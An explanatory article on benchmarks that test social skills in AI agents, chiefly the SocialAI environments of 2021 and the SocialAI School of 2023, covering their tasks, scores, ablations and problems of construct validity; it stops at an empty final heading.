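# Benchmarks for social skills in AI agents: testing multimodality, theory of mind and social games in separate environments

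## What it means to test a social skill separately

Benchmarks for social skills test how well an AI agent deals with other agents, such as whether it can ask for help, take its turn, work out what someone else believes, or notice that someone is lying. Each benchmark puts the agent in one or more environments, which are simulated settings with rules where the agent observes, acts and receives a score. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to test each social skill in its own environment.

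A small example shows why researchers would want to test a social skill separately. An agent has to leave a room by one of four doors. Nothing about the doors shows which one is right, so the agent has to ask somebody. Two guides in the room know the answer, but one of them always lies and names a wrong door. Another character knows which guide is honest and will say so.

The agent can get this wrong in several ways. It may never walk close enough to anyone to start a conversation. It may ask its question, hear "go to the red door" and fail to connect those words with the door in front of it. Or it may understand the answer but trust the liar who gave it.

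Suppose the agent picks the right door half the time. At least three kinds of agent would get this score. One asks a guide at random and believes the answer. Another always finds the honest guide but understands the reply only a third of the time and otherwise guesses, which gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. A third has perfect comprehension and judgement but reaches the guide in time on only a third of its attempts and guesses on the rest. Each agent needs a different fix, and the success rate alone doesn't show which one was tested.

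In *SocialAI 0.1*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) at Inria, the French computer science institute, built a room much like this one. They presented it as a first sample of a larger benchmark, with environments "each specialized for testing different social skills". If an agent passes the environment for talking and moving but fails the one for spotting liars, its designers know which skill to improve. That inference holds only if the liar environment measures how well the agent spots liars, and ensuring that it does is most of the difficulty.

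*NICE* (2026), a later benchmark of social intelligence, divides existing tests into two kinds. Some target a single well-defined ability, which makes their scores easy to interpret. Others are open-ended conversations, which are more realistic but less controlled. Separate environments are meant to combine some of the strengths of these older approaches by having the agent act and talk in a world small enough to control.

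### The three skills

Kovač and colleagues divided social competence into intertwined multimodality, theory of mind and social games.

Intertwined multimodality is the ability to choose when to speak, look or move, and to combine these, without a fixed order. Many earlier agents used both language and movement, but on a fixed schedule. In embodied question answering, a common task at the time, the agent always hears a question, moves around to find the answer, then speaks it, and the episode ends. In the room with four doors, the agent has to decide when to talk. It has to look for a guide, walk over, ask, listen and perhaps try someone else. If the honest guide is standing beside the right door, the agent can skip the last walk.

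Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, intentions, desires and knowledge, to others and to oneself. It includes noticing that a guide intends to mislead and recognising that someone holds a false belief. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classic test, the Sally-Anne task. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "on the table" has distinguished Sally's belief from the sandwich's actual location.

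The 2021 definition of theory of mind is broad enough to include imitation, so an agent that watches someone cut onions and then cuts onions itself counts as showing some. That seems a little too broad, since an agent could copy the movements without attributing any mental state to anyone. But the rest of the field uses the term loosely too. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, point out that psychologists separate reasoning about beliefs and knowledge from understanding emotions and social motives. False-belief stories test only the reasoning about beliefs, yet researchers have often treated a high score on them as evidence of theory of mind in general.

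Hu and colleagues point out a different ambiguity. Saying that a model "has" theory of mind may mean that it gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same computation. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

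A social game, in the 2021 sense, is a recurring pattern of interaction with roles and rules about who may do what and when. A child who plays turn-taking games learns that everyone gets a turn, and later applies this to conversation by not talking over people. In a game of catch, the catcher also learns what the thrower does, and can switch roles without learning the new one from scratch. The room with four doors contains only a crude version of a social game, in which the agent must stand next to the guide and ask where the exit is, since asking where the floor is doesn't help.

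### From social games to pragmatic frames

In July 2021, *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) renamed this last skill from "social games" to "pragmatic frames" but barely changed its definition. The idea comes from the developmental psychologist Jerome Bruner, who called it a "format". Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, an author of both SocialAI papers, had already helped bring it into robotics.

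A pragmatic frame is an interaction protocol that people learn by repeating it. Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues (2016), in *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction*, take Bruner's example of a mother reading a picture book with her son. She points and says "Look!", asks what it is, waits for him to respond, encourages him, and tells him it's a pineapple. On the next page, only the picture and the final word change. The place for that word is called the slot, and a child who knows the routine knows to listen there for something new. Some frames teach no particular content. In peekaboo, a face disappears and comes back, and it doesn't matter whether hands or a cloth hide it. Rohlfing, Wrede and colleagues (2016), in *An Alternative to Mapping a Word onto a Concept in Language Acquisition*, add that a frame always serves a joint goal, so it is more than a sequence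 of moves to memorise.

The new name came with a list of things an agent should be able to do. It should learn a frame that no programmer has written into it, pick out the content in the slot when somebody is teaching, and work out its partner's role from playing its own. It should also handle many different frames and notice when one changes to another, as when two footballers start chatting during a match. The list is more useful to a benchmark designer than the term "social game" was, because each item suggests an experiment. To test for roles, a designer could train the agent on one side of a shared task and then put it on the other.

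The SocialAI papers base their case for social skills in AI agents on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s. He held that many higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later inside one person, a step he called internalization. For example, a child counts aloud with an adult's help before counting silently. Jean Piaget saw the child as a "little scientist" who mostly tests the world alone. Kovač and colleagues thought that mainstream research on learning agents had followed Piaget, because its agents worked alone, finding their way through mazes and pushing objects about. Besides formats, Bruner contributed the idea of scaffolding, in which an adult takes over the parts of a task that are too hard for the child, then hands them back as the child improves. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) later built both ideas into its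 environments, alongside Michael Tomasello's theory of how children's social abilities develop.

### The other kind of social game

Later benchmarks use "social game" in the everyday sense of a game that several players try to win. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes 22 of these, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, a hidden-role game in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. *MINDGAMES* (2026) includes the word game Codenames and the hidden-role game Secret Mafia.

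What a social game score measures depends on which sense of the term is meant. In the 2021 sense, the skill being tested is picking up the rules of an interaction. The later sense covers games used to measure the skills needed to win them, such as guessing what others know or keeping a secret. An agent that wins at Werewolf may still be very poor at learning an unfamiliar routine from a partner who never explains it.

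### Two kinds of agent

The benchmarks also test different kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. The SocialAI agents of 2021, for example, practised for nearly 30 million steps in each environment. A language-model agent uses a model already trained on a large amount of text, so the environment can describe the situation in words and the model can respond with something to say or do.

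Reinforcement-learning agents and language models can fail the same test for unrelated reasons. A reinforcement-learning agent may never try asking a guide, in which case it is never rewarded for asking and doesn't learn to do it. A language model has been trained on text about people asking for directions, but it may succeed because it has also been trained on the test itself. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can keep updating closed models such as GPT-4 on new test items, which improves the answers but may not change the underlying computation.

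### Ways to isolate a skill

The simplest tool is a chance baseline, the score an agent gets without using the skill. If the agent has to pick the right door out of four, that is 25%. Choosing the baseline takes some care. In the room that Kovač and colleagues built, the agent also had to reach a door and say a passphrase, so an agent acting at random got out only 0.2% of the time. Their trained agent got out 26% of the time, which looks like real progress if the baseline is 0.2%. But it walked to any door and ignored everybody, so its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Games with unequal sides need a baseline too, and He and colleagues have every player move at random to find out how far the rules alone favour one side.

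An ablation removes one element of the agent or the task to see what depended on it. In the same experiment, an agent that could not hear any language also scored 26%, so hearing the guides had not helped. Researchers can also ablate the room by removing the liar. If the agent then succeeds, the liar was the obstacle, but the agent may not lack theory of mind. A room without a liar also needs fewer conversations, because the agent no longer has to consult one character about another. The length of the task is then a confound, meaning something other than the intended skill that affects the score.

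An asocial control goes further by removing the social part of a task and keeping the physical part. In many tasks in *The SocialAI School*, the agent must choose between two objects on the advice of a scripted peer, a character whose behaviour is programmed and does not learn. The asocial version has no peer and only one object. If an agent cannot open the single door in the asocial version, its failure with two doors in the social version is not evidence about its social abilities. An agent that passes the control but fails the social version may be struggling with either the peer or the choice between objects, since the social version adds both.

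A natural way to address the problem of the robot with the red dot is to test whether a skill transfers to a new situation. Kovač and colleagues trained an agent to follow a peer's pointing finger to the correct one of two objects, using five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers. The agent also practised opening a lone door with no peer around. It succeeded on 95.2% of the training tasks, which alone would have suggested that it understood pointing. When it faced two doors and a peer pointing at one of them, its success rate fell to 45.2%, no better than guessing. The agent could open doors and follow pointing to other objects, but it could not combine the two skills.

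The remaining tool compares whole tests with one another. A social skill is what psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, the way they measure height. Researchers can instead give several tests to many people or models and look at the correlations between the scores, where 1 means that two tests agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Scores on tests of the same skill should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other skills (discriminant validity).

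*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out both requirements, and its classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence. The test's parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising a person's mental state. These correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The mental-state part correlated more strongly with an ordinary vocabulary test, at 0.47, than with the other parts of the social intelligence test.

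Campbell and Fiske argued that every test mixes a trait with a method. Two questionnaires will agree to some extent simply because both are questionnaires. So they recommended measuring several traits, each with several methods, and checking that measures of the same trait using different methods agree more closely than measures of different traits using the same method.

Even in people, tests of theory of mind often correlate only weakly with each other. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave 207 adults a set of common tests and found mostly very weak correlations between them. One of these tests, Strange Stories, asks what a character means by an ironic or deceptive remark. Another asks people to name the mental state in a photograph of someone's eyes. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports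 an average correlation of 0.089 between these two tests across 27 samples. When two theory-of-mind benchmarks for AI disagree, it is hard to say which is at fault, because the human tests offer no settled standard to check them against.

AI benchmarks often have the opposite problem, with tests of different skills ranking models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, tended to give similar results. When the analysis separated judge-scored benchmarks from the rest, sharing a format strongly predicted agreement, while sharing a concept did not.

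This may be partly due to the models rather than the tests. Desai and colleagues did not correct for general ability, and if strong models are better than weak ones at nearly everything, even two well-made tests of different skills will produce similar rankings. They also left out every benchmark that takes more than one turn, including environments where an agent has to walk up to somebody and ask.

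## SocialAI, 2021: seven small worlds with scripted characters

In July 2021, three months after publishing the environment with four doors, Kovač and colleagues released the full benchmark, SocialAI 1.0. It has seven environments. Six are separate tasks with their own characters, and the seventh draws one of the six at random for each episode. To study complicated social situations without using too much computing time, the designers kept the rooms tiny and the sentences short, and scripted every character except the learning agent.

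### Rooms, views and sentences

Each environment is a single room on an 8 by 8 grid, which the group built on MiniGrid, an open-source toolkit for grid worlds. The agent sees a block of 7 by 7 squares in front of it and nothing behind it. It receives four numbers for each square instead of an image. They give the object's type, colour, status and direction, so a blue wizard facing down is (11, 2, 0, 1). The characters' speech arrives as text with the speaker's name in front.

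At each step the agent can move, speak, or do both. To speak, it picks a template and a noun. The April version of the four-door room allowed 64 sentences, including "Where is the exit", "Open sesame" and "Close the fridge". The templates keep every sentence grammatical, but the agent has to discover which few have any effect, and on whom.

The agent earns a reward only when it completes the whole task. The reward is

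r = 1 − 0.9 × (t / t_max),

where t is the number of steps it took and t_max is the limit for that environment. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 earns 0.82, and one that finishes on the last step earns 0.1. Choosing the wrong door earns nothing, however good the conversation that came before it. For the published scores, the group simply counted the percentage of episodes that the agent solved.

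### The tasks

TalkItOut is the room with four doors, an honest guide, a liar, and a wizard who knows which guide is which. The July version raises the limit from 40 steps to 100 and requires the agent to stand in front of a character and ask "How are you?" before that character will help. Colours, positions and names change between episodes, so the honest guide is sometimes Jack and sometimes John. In a successful episode, the agent might greet the wizard and learn that it should ask John. It would then find John, greet him, learn that the blue door is the right one, walk there and say "Open sesame".

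In Dance, a character calls out "Look at me!", performs three dance steps, and then tells the agent to repeat them. Each step is a left turn, a right turn or a move forward. Half the time the character also says one of four phrases during the step, such as "Shake your head". The agent has to reproduce all three steps, including any phrases, and can keep trying until the 20-step limit.

CoinThief puts six coins in the room and a thief next to the agent. The thief demands all the agent's coins. The agent hands over coins by naming a number, and it succeeds if that number exactly matches how many coins the thief can see. The thief's view is a block of 5 by 5 squares, smaller than the agent's own. The thief first faces the agent and then glances left or right, so the agent has to remember two views and add up the coins in them. The episode ends if the agent steps forward.

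ShowMe has one locked door and three switches. When the agent makes eye contact with the character in the room, the character says "Look at me", presses the correct switch and walks out. The door then locks again. A pressed switch looks the same as an unpressed one, so the agent must watch where the character goes. The agent can press only once, and it gets no reward if it leaves before the character does.

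DiverseExit again has four doors and one character who can direct the agent to the exit. The character is one of twelve, each of which requires a different approach. One requires the agent to stand next to it, poke it, make eye contact and ask "Where is the exit". Another requires the agent to keep its distance, avoid eye contact and ask "Which is the correct door". If the agent asks in the wrong way the first time, the character will not give directions for the rest of the episode.

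In Help, a strip of lava divides the room. The Exiter is on the right with two locked doors, and the Helper is on the left with a switch for each door. Pressing both switches ends the episode without a reward, so the two have to settle on one door. In training, the agent always plays the Exiter. The scripted Helper walks to the switch for the door closer to the agent and waits for eye contact before pressing it. In the test, the agent plays the Helper for the first time, and a scripted Exiter stands at a door and waits.

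SocialEnv mixes these six tasks. The agent is placed in one of them without being told which, and has to recognise it from what it finds there. For example, a wizard and two guides mean that it is in TalkItOut.

### Which skills each task needs

Kovač and colleagues listed the skills each environment requires, with two plus signs presumably meaning that a skill is needed more. They include joint attention under theory of mind. It means that two parties attend to the same thing and both know that they do.

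| Skill | TalkItOut | Dance | CoinThief | DiverseExit | ShowMe | Help | SocialEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intertwined multimodality | ++ | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | | ++ |
| Theory of mind: inferring intent | ++ | + | + | ++ | + | ++ | ++ |
| Theory of mind: false belief | | | ++ | | | | ++ |
| Theory of mind: imitating peers | | ++ | + | | | + | ++ |
| Theory of mind: joint attention | | | | ++ | + | + | ++ |
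| Pragmatic frames: diversity | + | + | + | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| Pragmatic frames: teaching | | + | | | + | | ++ |
| Pragmatic frames: roles | | | | | | ++ | ++ |

Some of the marks in the table are odd. ShowMe has the heavier mark for diversity of frames, although DiverseExit is the task with twelve frames. Swapping the ShowMe and DiverseExit columns would fix this, but ShowMe would then lose its mark for teaching, which it clearly deserves. CoinThief has a mark for imitation, although nobody in it demonstrates anything. The table is best read as the designers' rough judgement of what each task involves.

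Even so, the table shows how far the benchmark had moved from the April plan, in which each environment would specialise in a different skill. All six tasks require some theory of mind and some grasp of pragmatic frames, and all but Help also require intertwined multimodality. An agent could fail ShowMe for any of five reasons listed in the table.

The eight rows are too coarse to show why an agent solves one task and fails another. TalkItOut and DiverseExit, for example, have identical marks except in the row for joint attention, but DiverseExit also gives the agent half as many steps, twelve sets of manners to learn and no second chance after a bad question. An agent that solved TalkItOut could have perfect joint attention and still fail DiverseExit because it mixed up two of the characters.

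### What the agents scored

The group tested one main agent, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes a neural network more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. They took the network from earlier work on agents that follow written instructions in grid worlds. One part of it processes the agent's view, another processes the dialogue so far, and a memory carries information from step to step. They added a second output so the agent could talk as well as move.

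They also trained two variants. One received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for hearing a sentence or seeing an object that was new in that episode. The other, the "unsocial" agent, could not perceive the characters, and its score on each task serves as the baseline.

Every agent trained for 30 million steps in each environment. The group repeated each run 16 times with different random seeds and tested the results on a fixed set of 500 episodes. Including the modified environments for the case studies, this came to 480 runs of about 42 hours each. The average success rates were:

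| Environment | PPO | PPO with exploration bonus | Unsocial PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Dance | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| CoinThief | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| DiverseExit | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| ShowMe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Help (as the Helper) | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| SocialEnv | 6% | 8% | not tested |

On TalkItOut, PPO and the unsocial agent both got out 25% of the time, the same rate as ignoring everyone and picking a door at random. The PPO agent had learned skills such as how to walk to a door and which of its many sentences opens one, but it had learned nothing from the characters.

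An agent can easily get stuck here, because it must combine several new behaviours to improve further. It has to approach a character, greet it, ask the right question and connect the answer with a door. None of these behaviours is rewarded on its own, and each uses up steps, which lowers the reward.

In DiverseExit, the incentive to ask for directions can be weak. An agent that already understands directions but picks one of the twelve ways of asking at random gets an answer one time in twelve and otherwise guesses. It succeeds in 1/12 + (11/12 × 1/4), or about 31%, of episodes, only six percentage points more than an agent that never asks. If guessing takes 8 of the 50 steps and asking first takes 20, the guesser's average reward is about 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.21 and the asker's is about 0.31 × 0.64 = 0.20. At this stage of learning, asking for directions therefore earns slightly less reward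 than heading for the nearest door.

ShowMe is even worse, because the agent has to make eye contact, let the character leave, press the correct switch and then walk out. An agent that reached the switches and guessed would be right a third of the time, so a score of zero means the agents almost never reached them and had almost no rewards to learn from.

The scores on Dance and CoinThief are slightly above the unsocial agent's, so perceiving the characters may have helped there. Any help in Dance was tiny, because PPO's 3% success rate is close to what an agent could get by guessing. A dance without any words comes up one time in eight, and there are 27 possible sequences of movements. An agent that stays silent and tries five different sequences, about as many as fit in the time left, would succeed 5/27 × 1/8, or 2.3%, of the time.

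SocialEnv mixes all six tasks, so it requires every skill they test. PPO scored 6% on it, compared with an average of about 18% across the six separate tasks. Less practice at each task may explain the low score, because the agent had the same 30 million steps for six tasks that other agents had for one. It apparently failed to learn even some of the guessing strategies that worked in the separate tasks.

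### Removing the liar

A low score does not show why an agent failed, so Kovač and colleagues chose three environments and tried to find out what made each one hard. They used TalkItOut to study intertwined multimodality, CoinThief to study theory of mind, and Help to study pragmatic frames.

For TalkItOut they took out the lying guide. Kovač and colleagues had already run this experiment in April, and their figures are the more precise ones:

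| Agent | With the liar | Without the liar |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with exploration bonus | 23.6% | 99.6% |
| PPO | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| PPO without hearing | 26.0% | 24.6% |
| Random actions | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Removing the liar did not help the ordinary agent, because it never talked to anyone. The agent with the bonus did talk, and without the liar it solved the task almost every time. The group concluded that the agents had trouble with both parts of the task, holding a conversation while moving around and working out who meant well.

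Good evidence supports the first part. The same network went from 25% to nearly 100% once it had a reason to start conversations, so it did poorly in the simpler room because it never tried talking. Learning to ask is also a research problem in its own right. *Asking for Knowledge* (2022) studied agents that query a source of information in words, in similar grid worlds but with less focus on the social side.

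The evidence about the liar is much weaker. An agent that can follow directions but doesn't know that anyone might lie would ask one of the guides, believe the answer and get out about half the time. The agent with the bonus got out only 23.6% of the time in April and 12% in July, so it seems that it never learned to use directions at all when there was a liar in the room.

This could happen in several ways without any failure of theory of mind. For example, the liar makes the connection between the words and the doors harder to learn. In the simpler room, going where the guide says always works, so the agent soon finds the connection, but with the liar present it works only half the time.

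Removing the liar shortens the conversation, which is another confound because the agent has less to remember. Memory clearly mattered, since the agent failed even in the room without the liar when the group removed the network's step-to-step memory. With each of three other changes to how the network processed text or images, the agent could still solve the simpler room but not the original one.

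The exploration bonus may also have caused problems. In April the formula was C / (N + 1)^M, where N is how often the agent has already heard a sentence in that episode. With M set to 50, the agent earns the full bonus C the first time it hears a sentence and practically nothing after that. But the liar picks a new false direction each time the agent asks, so it can supply up to three new sentences while the honest guide has only one, and the agent can collect more bonuses by talking to the liar. In July the group also raised the bonus. By their published formula and settings, one new sentence was worth close to 1, about as much as solving the whole task, compared with 0.125 in April. The July agent may have done worse than guessing because it could earn more by talking than by leaving.

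A better control would keep the two-step conversation and remove only the deceit. For example, an honest guide could refuse to answer until the agent has spoken to the wizard. If agents solved that room and still failed with the liar, that would be much stronger evidence that the lying was the problem.

Even a perfect score on the original task would leave some doubt about what the agent had understood. The wizard says "Ask John", and each line of dialogue begins with the speaker's name. An agent could learn to find the line that starts with the name the wizard gave and go to the door mentioned in it. That rule works every time without any concept of honesty or intent. Kovač and colleagues pointed out that an agent could also question a guide repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. This is closer to how a person might catch a liar, but an agent could also learn it as a rule about inconsistent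 text.

### Marking the coins

In CoinThief, the group marked the coins visible to the thief with a different code from the rest. The agent then only had to count the marked coins, without working out what the thief could see. The success rate rose from 45% to 81% for PPO and from 47% to 75% for the agent with the bonus. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the two agents was not.

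This experiment is more informative than the one with the liar because the scores are well above zero and there are more of them to compare. An agent that could not perceive the thief scored 38%, presumably because some numbers of coins come up more often than others. Perceiving the thief added 7 points, and marking the coins added another 36. The remaining 19 points are errors that PPO made even when it had no social problem to solve. Some of these errors may occur because the thief faces the agent and may see coins behind it, in which case the agent has to turn and keep count across several views.

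The 36-point difference does not isolate the effect of lacking theory of mind. Without the marks, the agent has to learn that the thief sees 25 squares, work out which squares those are from the thief's position and direction, and remember where the thief looked a few steps ago. It would face the same problem if a security camera replaced the thief. The group could have tested how much of the difficulty was social by asking the agent to count the coins in the beam of a lamp that swings to one side.

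The label "false belief" also seems too strong. The thief does believe that the agent has fewer coins than it really has, but the agent can succeed by working out what the thief sees, without inferring what the thief believes. Developmental psychologists treat these as different abilities. Kovač and colleagues (2023) described an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took food only when a dominant one could not see it, and they classed this as inferring what another perceives. CoinThief requires much the same inference, plus some counting.

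### Swapping the roles

In the case study on Help, the researchers changed the agent's role but not the environment. As the Exiter, the agent reached almost perfect success in under two million steps. When switched to the Helper role without further training, it succeeded at most 15% of the time. The unsocial agent had the highest score of the three, although the differences were not significant.

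Kovač and colleagues watched the agents and found that they still behaved like Exiters. The few successes were mostly luck, because PPO picks actions partly at random and the agents sometimes pressed a switch by accident. An agent that deliberately pressed either switch and then looked at its partner would succeed about half the time, so with a 15% success rate, the agents had hardly begun to act as Helpers.

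The group concluded that the agent had learned only its own side of the interaction. That is probably true, but the test was unlikely to show anything else. The Helper stands in a part of the room where the agent has never been, next to switches it has never used. A network trained only on the other side of the room might fail there even if it had no partner to help. The 2023 version of the environments includes asocial controls for this sort of problem.

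Help is also stricter than at least one test that psychologists have used on children. In a study that Kovač and colleagues described in 2023, pairs of children learned a two-role task, swapped roles, and learned it again. Children needed fewer attempts after the swap, but apes did not. Counting attempts measures how much someone has learned about the partner's role, even if they can't play it perfectly at once. The 2021 definition of the skill allowed for "little or no additional training", but Help tested only the case with none. An agent that could have mastered the Helper's role in a tenth of the usual time would have received the same low score as one starting from nothing.

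### Scores near the floor

The agent scored 45% on the task about false belief, 25% on the one about liars and 0% on the one about being taught, but these differences mostly reflect how easy each task is to guess. Subtracting the unsocial agent's score leaves 7 points for CoinThief, 2 for Dance, 1 for DiverseExit, none for TalkItOut or ShowMe, and minus 3 for Help. Apart from CoinThief, these margins give little basis for ranking the agent's social skills.

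This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that scores bunch together at the bottom. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that items far beyond current systems' abilities may not help to tell those systems apart, just as items that are far too easy do not. SocialAI rewards and scores only complete success, so on ShowMe an agent that has learned to make eye contact and watch the demonstration can score zero, the same as one that spends the episode facing a wall.

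Scores near the floor can even rank a more promising agent below a less promising one. On TalkItOut in July, the agent with the exploration bonus scored 12% and the unsocial agent scored 25%. Yet only the agent with the bonus had learned to start conversations, which let it solve the room without the liar.

The floor effect also rules out Campbell and Fiske's check for convergent and discriminant validity, which relies on correlations and so needs scores that vary. SocialAI 1.0 tests three versions of one network, and nearly all their scores are at or around the guessing rate. Whether its environments measure separate skills is therefore still an open question, and testing more failing agents would not have answered it.

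*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) deals with the same problem in a very different benchmark, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line. When a leaderboard shows that no agent has solved a task, the task could be hard or defective. The paper recommends leaving a case unresolved when there isn't enough evidence to decide. ShowMe is a good candidate for this, because no agent ever solved it and the group did no case study on it.

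When agents score too low for a test to measure a skill, one remedy is to help them with everything except that skill. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this in a later grid world based on the game *Among Us*, where language models play crewmates who carry out tasks and hidden impostors who sabotage them. Even the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only about half its tasks, because the models kept getting stuck or wandering back and forth. *SocialGrid* therefore added a planning assistant that suggests the best next move. This is the reverse of an asocial control, since it removes the physical difficulty and keeps the social part. With the assistant, GPT-OSS-120B completed every task in a version without impostors.

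Shindo and colleagues could then measure the social skill more directly, and the models did poorly on that too. In games with five crewmates and two impostors, each crewmate chooses among six other players, so a random vote picks an impostor 33% of the time. The models averaged 29.9%. The assistant also hadn't entirely removed the physical problem. Impostors won about 93% of games, which the group attributed largely to crewmates running out of time before finishing their tasks. A model's rating as a crewmate therefore still depended partly on how well it navigated the map. But *SocialGrid* records how often an agent reaches a task, finishes it and votes correctly as three separate numbers, so readers can at least see which part went wrong.

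SocialAI's results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small network from 2020 that started with no knowledge of language and had to discover by trial and error that asking a question can be useful. Kovač and colleagues concluded from its failures that agents needed better architectures, perhaps with a built-in way to model other minds. But in their own experiments, a small reward for hearing new sentences was enough for the same network to solve the room without the liar, so at least part of the failure came from a lack of exploration rather than a missing social skill. Two years later, the same researchers presented their new environments as a tool for running experiments and wrote that they did not aim to create a benchmark.

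## The SocialAI School, 2023: building the social part of a task from parameters

The 2021 benchmark gave an agent a score for each room, but a low score did not show which part of the room had caused it. To find out, Kovač and colleagues had to make altered copies of three rooms, including one with the lying character removed. The SocialAI School, which the group released in 2023, makes such changes routine. A researcher chooses settings for a family of rooms, and the program uses them to build a new room at the start of each episode. Some settings control the scripted peer and others control the objects, so a researcher can change the social part of a task without changing the physical part.

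Kovač and colleagues asked how to tell whether an agent has a particular social ability, what the simplest form of that ability would be, and how an agent might acquire it. A fixed set of rooms doesn't help much with the last two questions, which need experiments with their own training rooms, test rooms and control groups. This is probably why the group offered a kit for building experiments instead of a second benchmark.

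In the 2024 journal version of the paper, Kovač and colleagues defended studying a social ability on its own by comparing it to multiple object tracking, the ability to follow several moving things at once. People rely on this ability when they drive, and AI researchers made it a separate goal, even though someone might one day build a self-driving car that does without it. Similarly, people who play Pictionary work out what the person drawing wants them to think, but a program might win without doing so. A high score at Pictionary would therefore not show whether a program had the ability, which is a good reason to test it separately. But the comparison also implies that an agent could fail the separate test and still do well at the whole task.

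### Tomasello's stages

The group also replaced its three skills with categories from Michael Tomasello, who has run experiments on social abilities in children and apes. Tomasello wants to explain how children learn from a culture and eventually add to it. In his theory of shared intentionality, children's social abilities change twice. At about nine months, a child begins to form a "we" with one partner. Both understand that they share a goal and have separate roles, and each knows that the other is attending to the goal too. At about three years, the child begins to think as a member of a group, and may correct another child for breaking a norm because that isn't how people here do things.

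The School covers abilities that develop before and around the nine-month change. Its tasks draw on Tomasello's concepts of "social cognition" (working out what someone else sees and sharing attention with them), "communication" (pointing and simple words) and "cultural learning" (imitation and learning a partner's role). The group also took scaffolding and pragmatic frames from Bruner, and now called the frames "formats", Bruner's own term.

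Intertwined multimodality is no longer on the list. The agent can still move and speak, but no experiment is designed to test how well it combines the two. Parts of theory of mind remain, as separate abilities. Tomasello seldom uses the term, and he distinguishes abilities that it groups together. A child can imagine what another person knows by taking one perspective at a time, but dealing with false beliefs requires coordinating two conflicting perspectives, which develops later. The School includes a task similar to CoinThief, which was labeled a false-belief task in 2021. The group describes the newer task as inferring another's field of view, which is a better label.

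### Sampling a room

The settings form a tree with two kinds of node. A parameter node represents a choice, such as which objects to put in the room, and the value nodes below it are the options. The program picks one value for each parameter, then sets every parameter under that value. This lets it skip irrelevant choices. For example, it has to set who plays which role in a room for two collaborators, but not in a room where the peer only gives advice.

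Sampling starts at the top with the type of environment. In an information-seeking room, the peer helps the agent find a hidden apple. In a collaboration room, the two have to work together, and in an adversarial room the agent has to eat the apple while the peer isn't looking. Suppose the program picks information-seeking. It now needs a value for each of these parameters:

| Parameter | Possible values |
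|---|---|
| Problem | boxes, switches, levers, marble, generators or doors |
| Number of objects | one, or two with only one correct |
| Peer | present or absent |
| Introduction | none, eye contact, saying "Help, please", or both together |
| Help | the peer gives a cue, or fetches the apple itself |
| Cue | pointing, naming a colour, "Cold" to "Hot", or a demonstration |

Suppose the program picks boxes, two objects, a peer, eye contact, a cue and pointing. It then builds a room with, for instance, a red box and a blue box, and hides the apple in the red one. The peer turns towards the agent and waits. When the agent looks straight back at it, the peer walks to a spot from which it can point without ambiguity, such as the same row as the red box, and points. The agent goes to the red box, opens it and eats the apple that appears. Opening the blue box would have blocked both boxes for the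 rest of the episode. The agent has 80 steps, and its reward for the apple shrinks with each step.

Now suppose the researcher changes only the cue, so the peer says "red" instead of pointing. The boxes and the actions that open them stay the same. In the 2021 benchmark, moving from one room to another changed the characters, the time limit, the objects and the social problem at once. In The SocialAI School, the six problems, four introductions and four cues already give 96 combinations, and a researcher can compare any two that differ in only one respect.

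Even so, changing the cue changes more than the social skill being tested. The colour the peer names stays in the agent's record of the dialogue, while a gesture is visible only when the agent is looking at the peer. The agent doesn't have to recognise a pointing arm, because it receives the peer as seven numbers, one of which gives the pointing direction relative to the agent. With the "Cold" to "Hot" cue, the peer says at every step how close the agent is to the right object, so the agent has to move around and use the changes in these comments to find it.

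The group trained PPO agents much like those of 2021 on three of these cues. Success on the training problems was 95.2% with pointing, 95.9% with colours and 71.4% with "Cold" to "Hot". The last average is lower because training was unstable, and two of the eight runs collapsed to 0%. The other six must have averaged about 95% (0.714 × 8/6), which is about the same as with the other cues. The agents also differed slightly, as the one that learned from pointing received its exploration bonus for new sights and the other two received theirs for new words.

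### Pointing at a door

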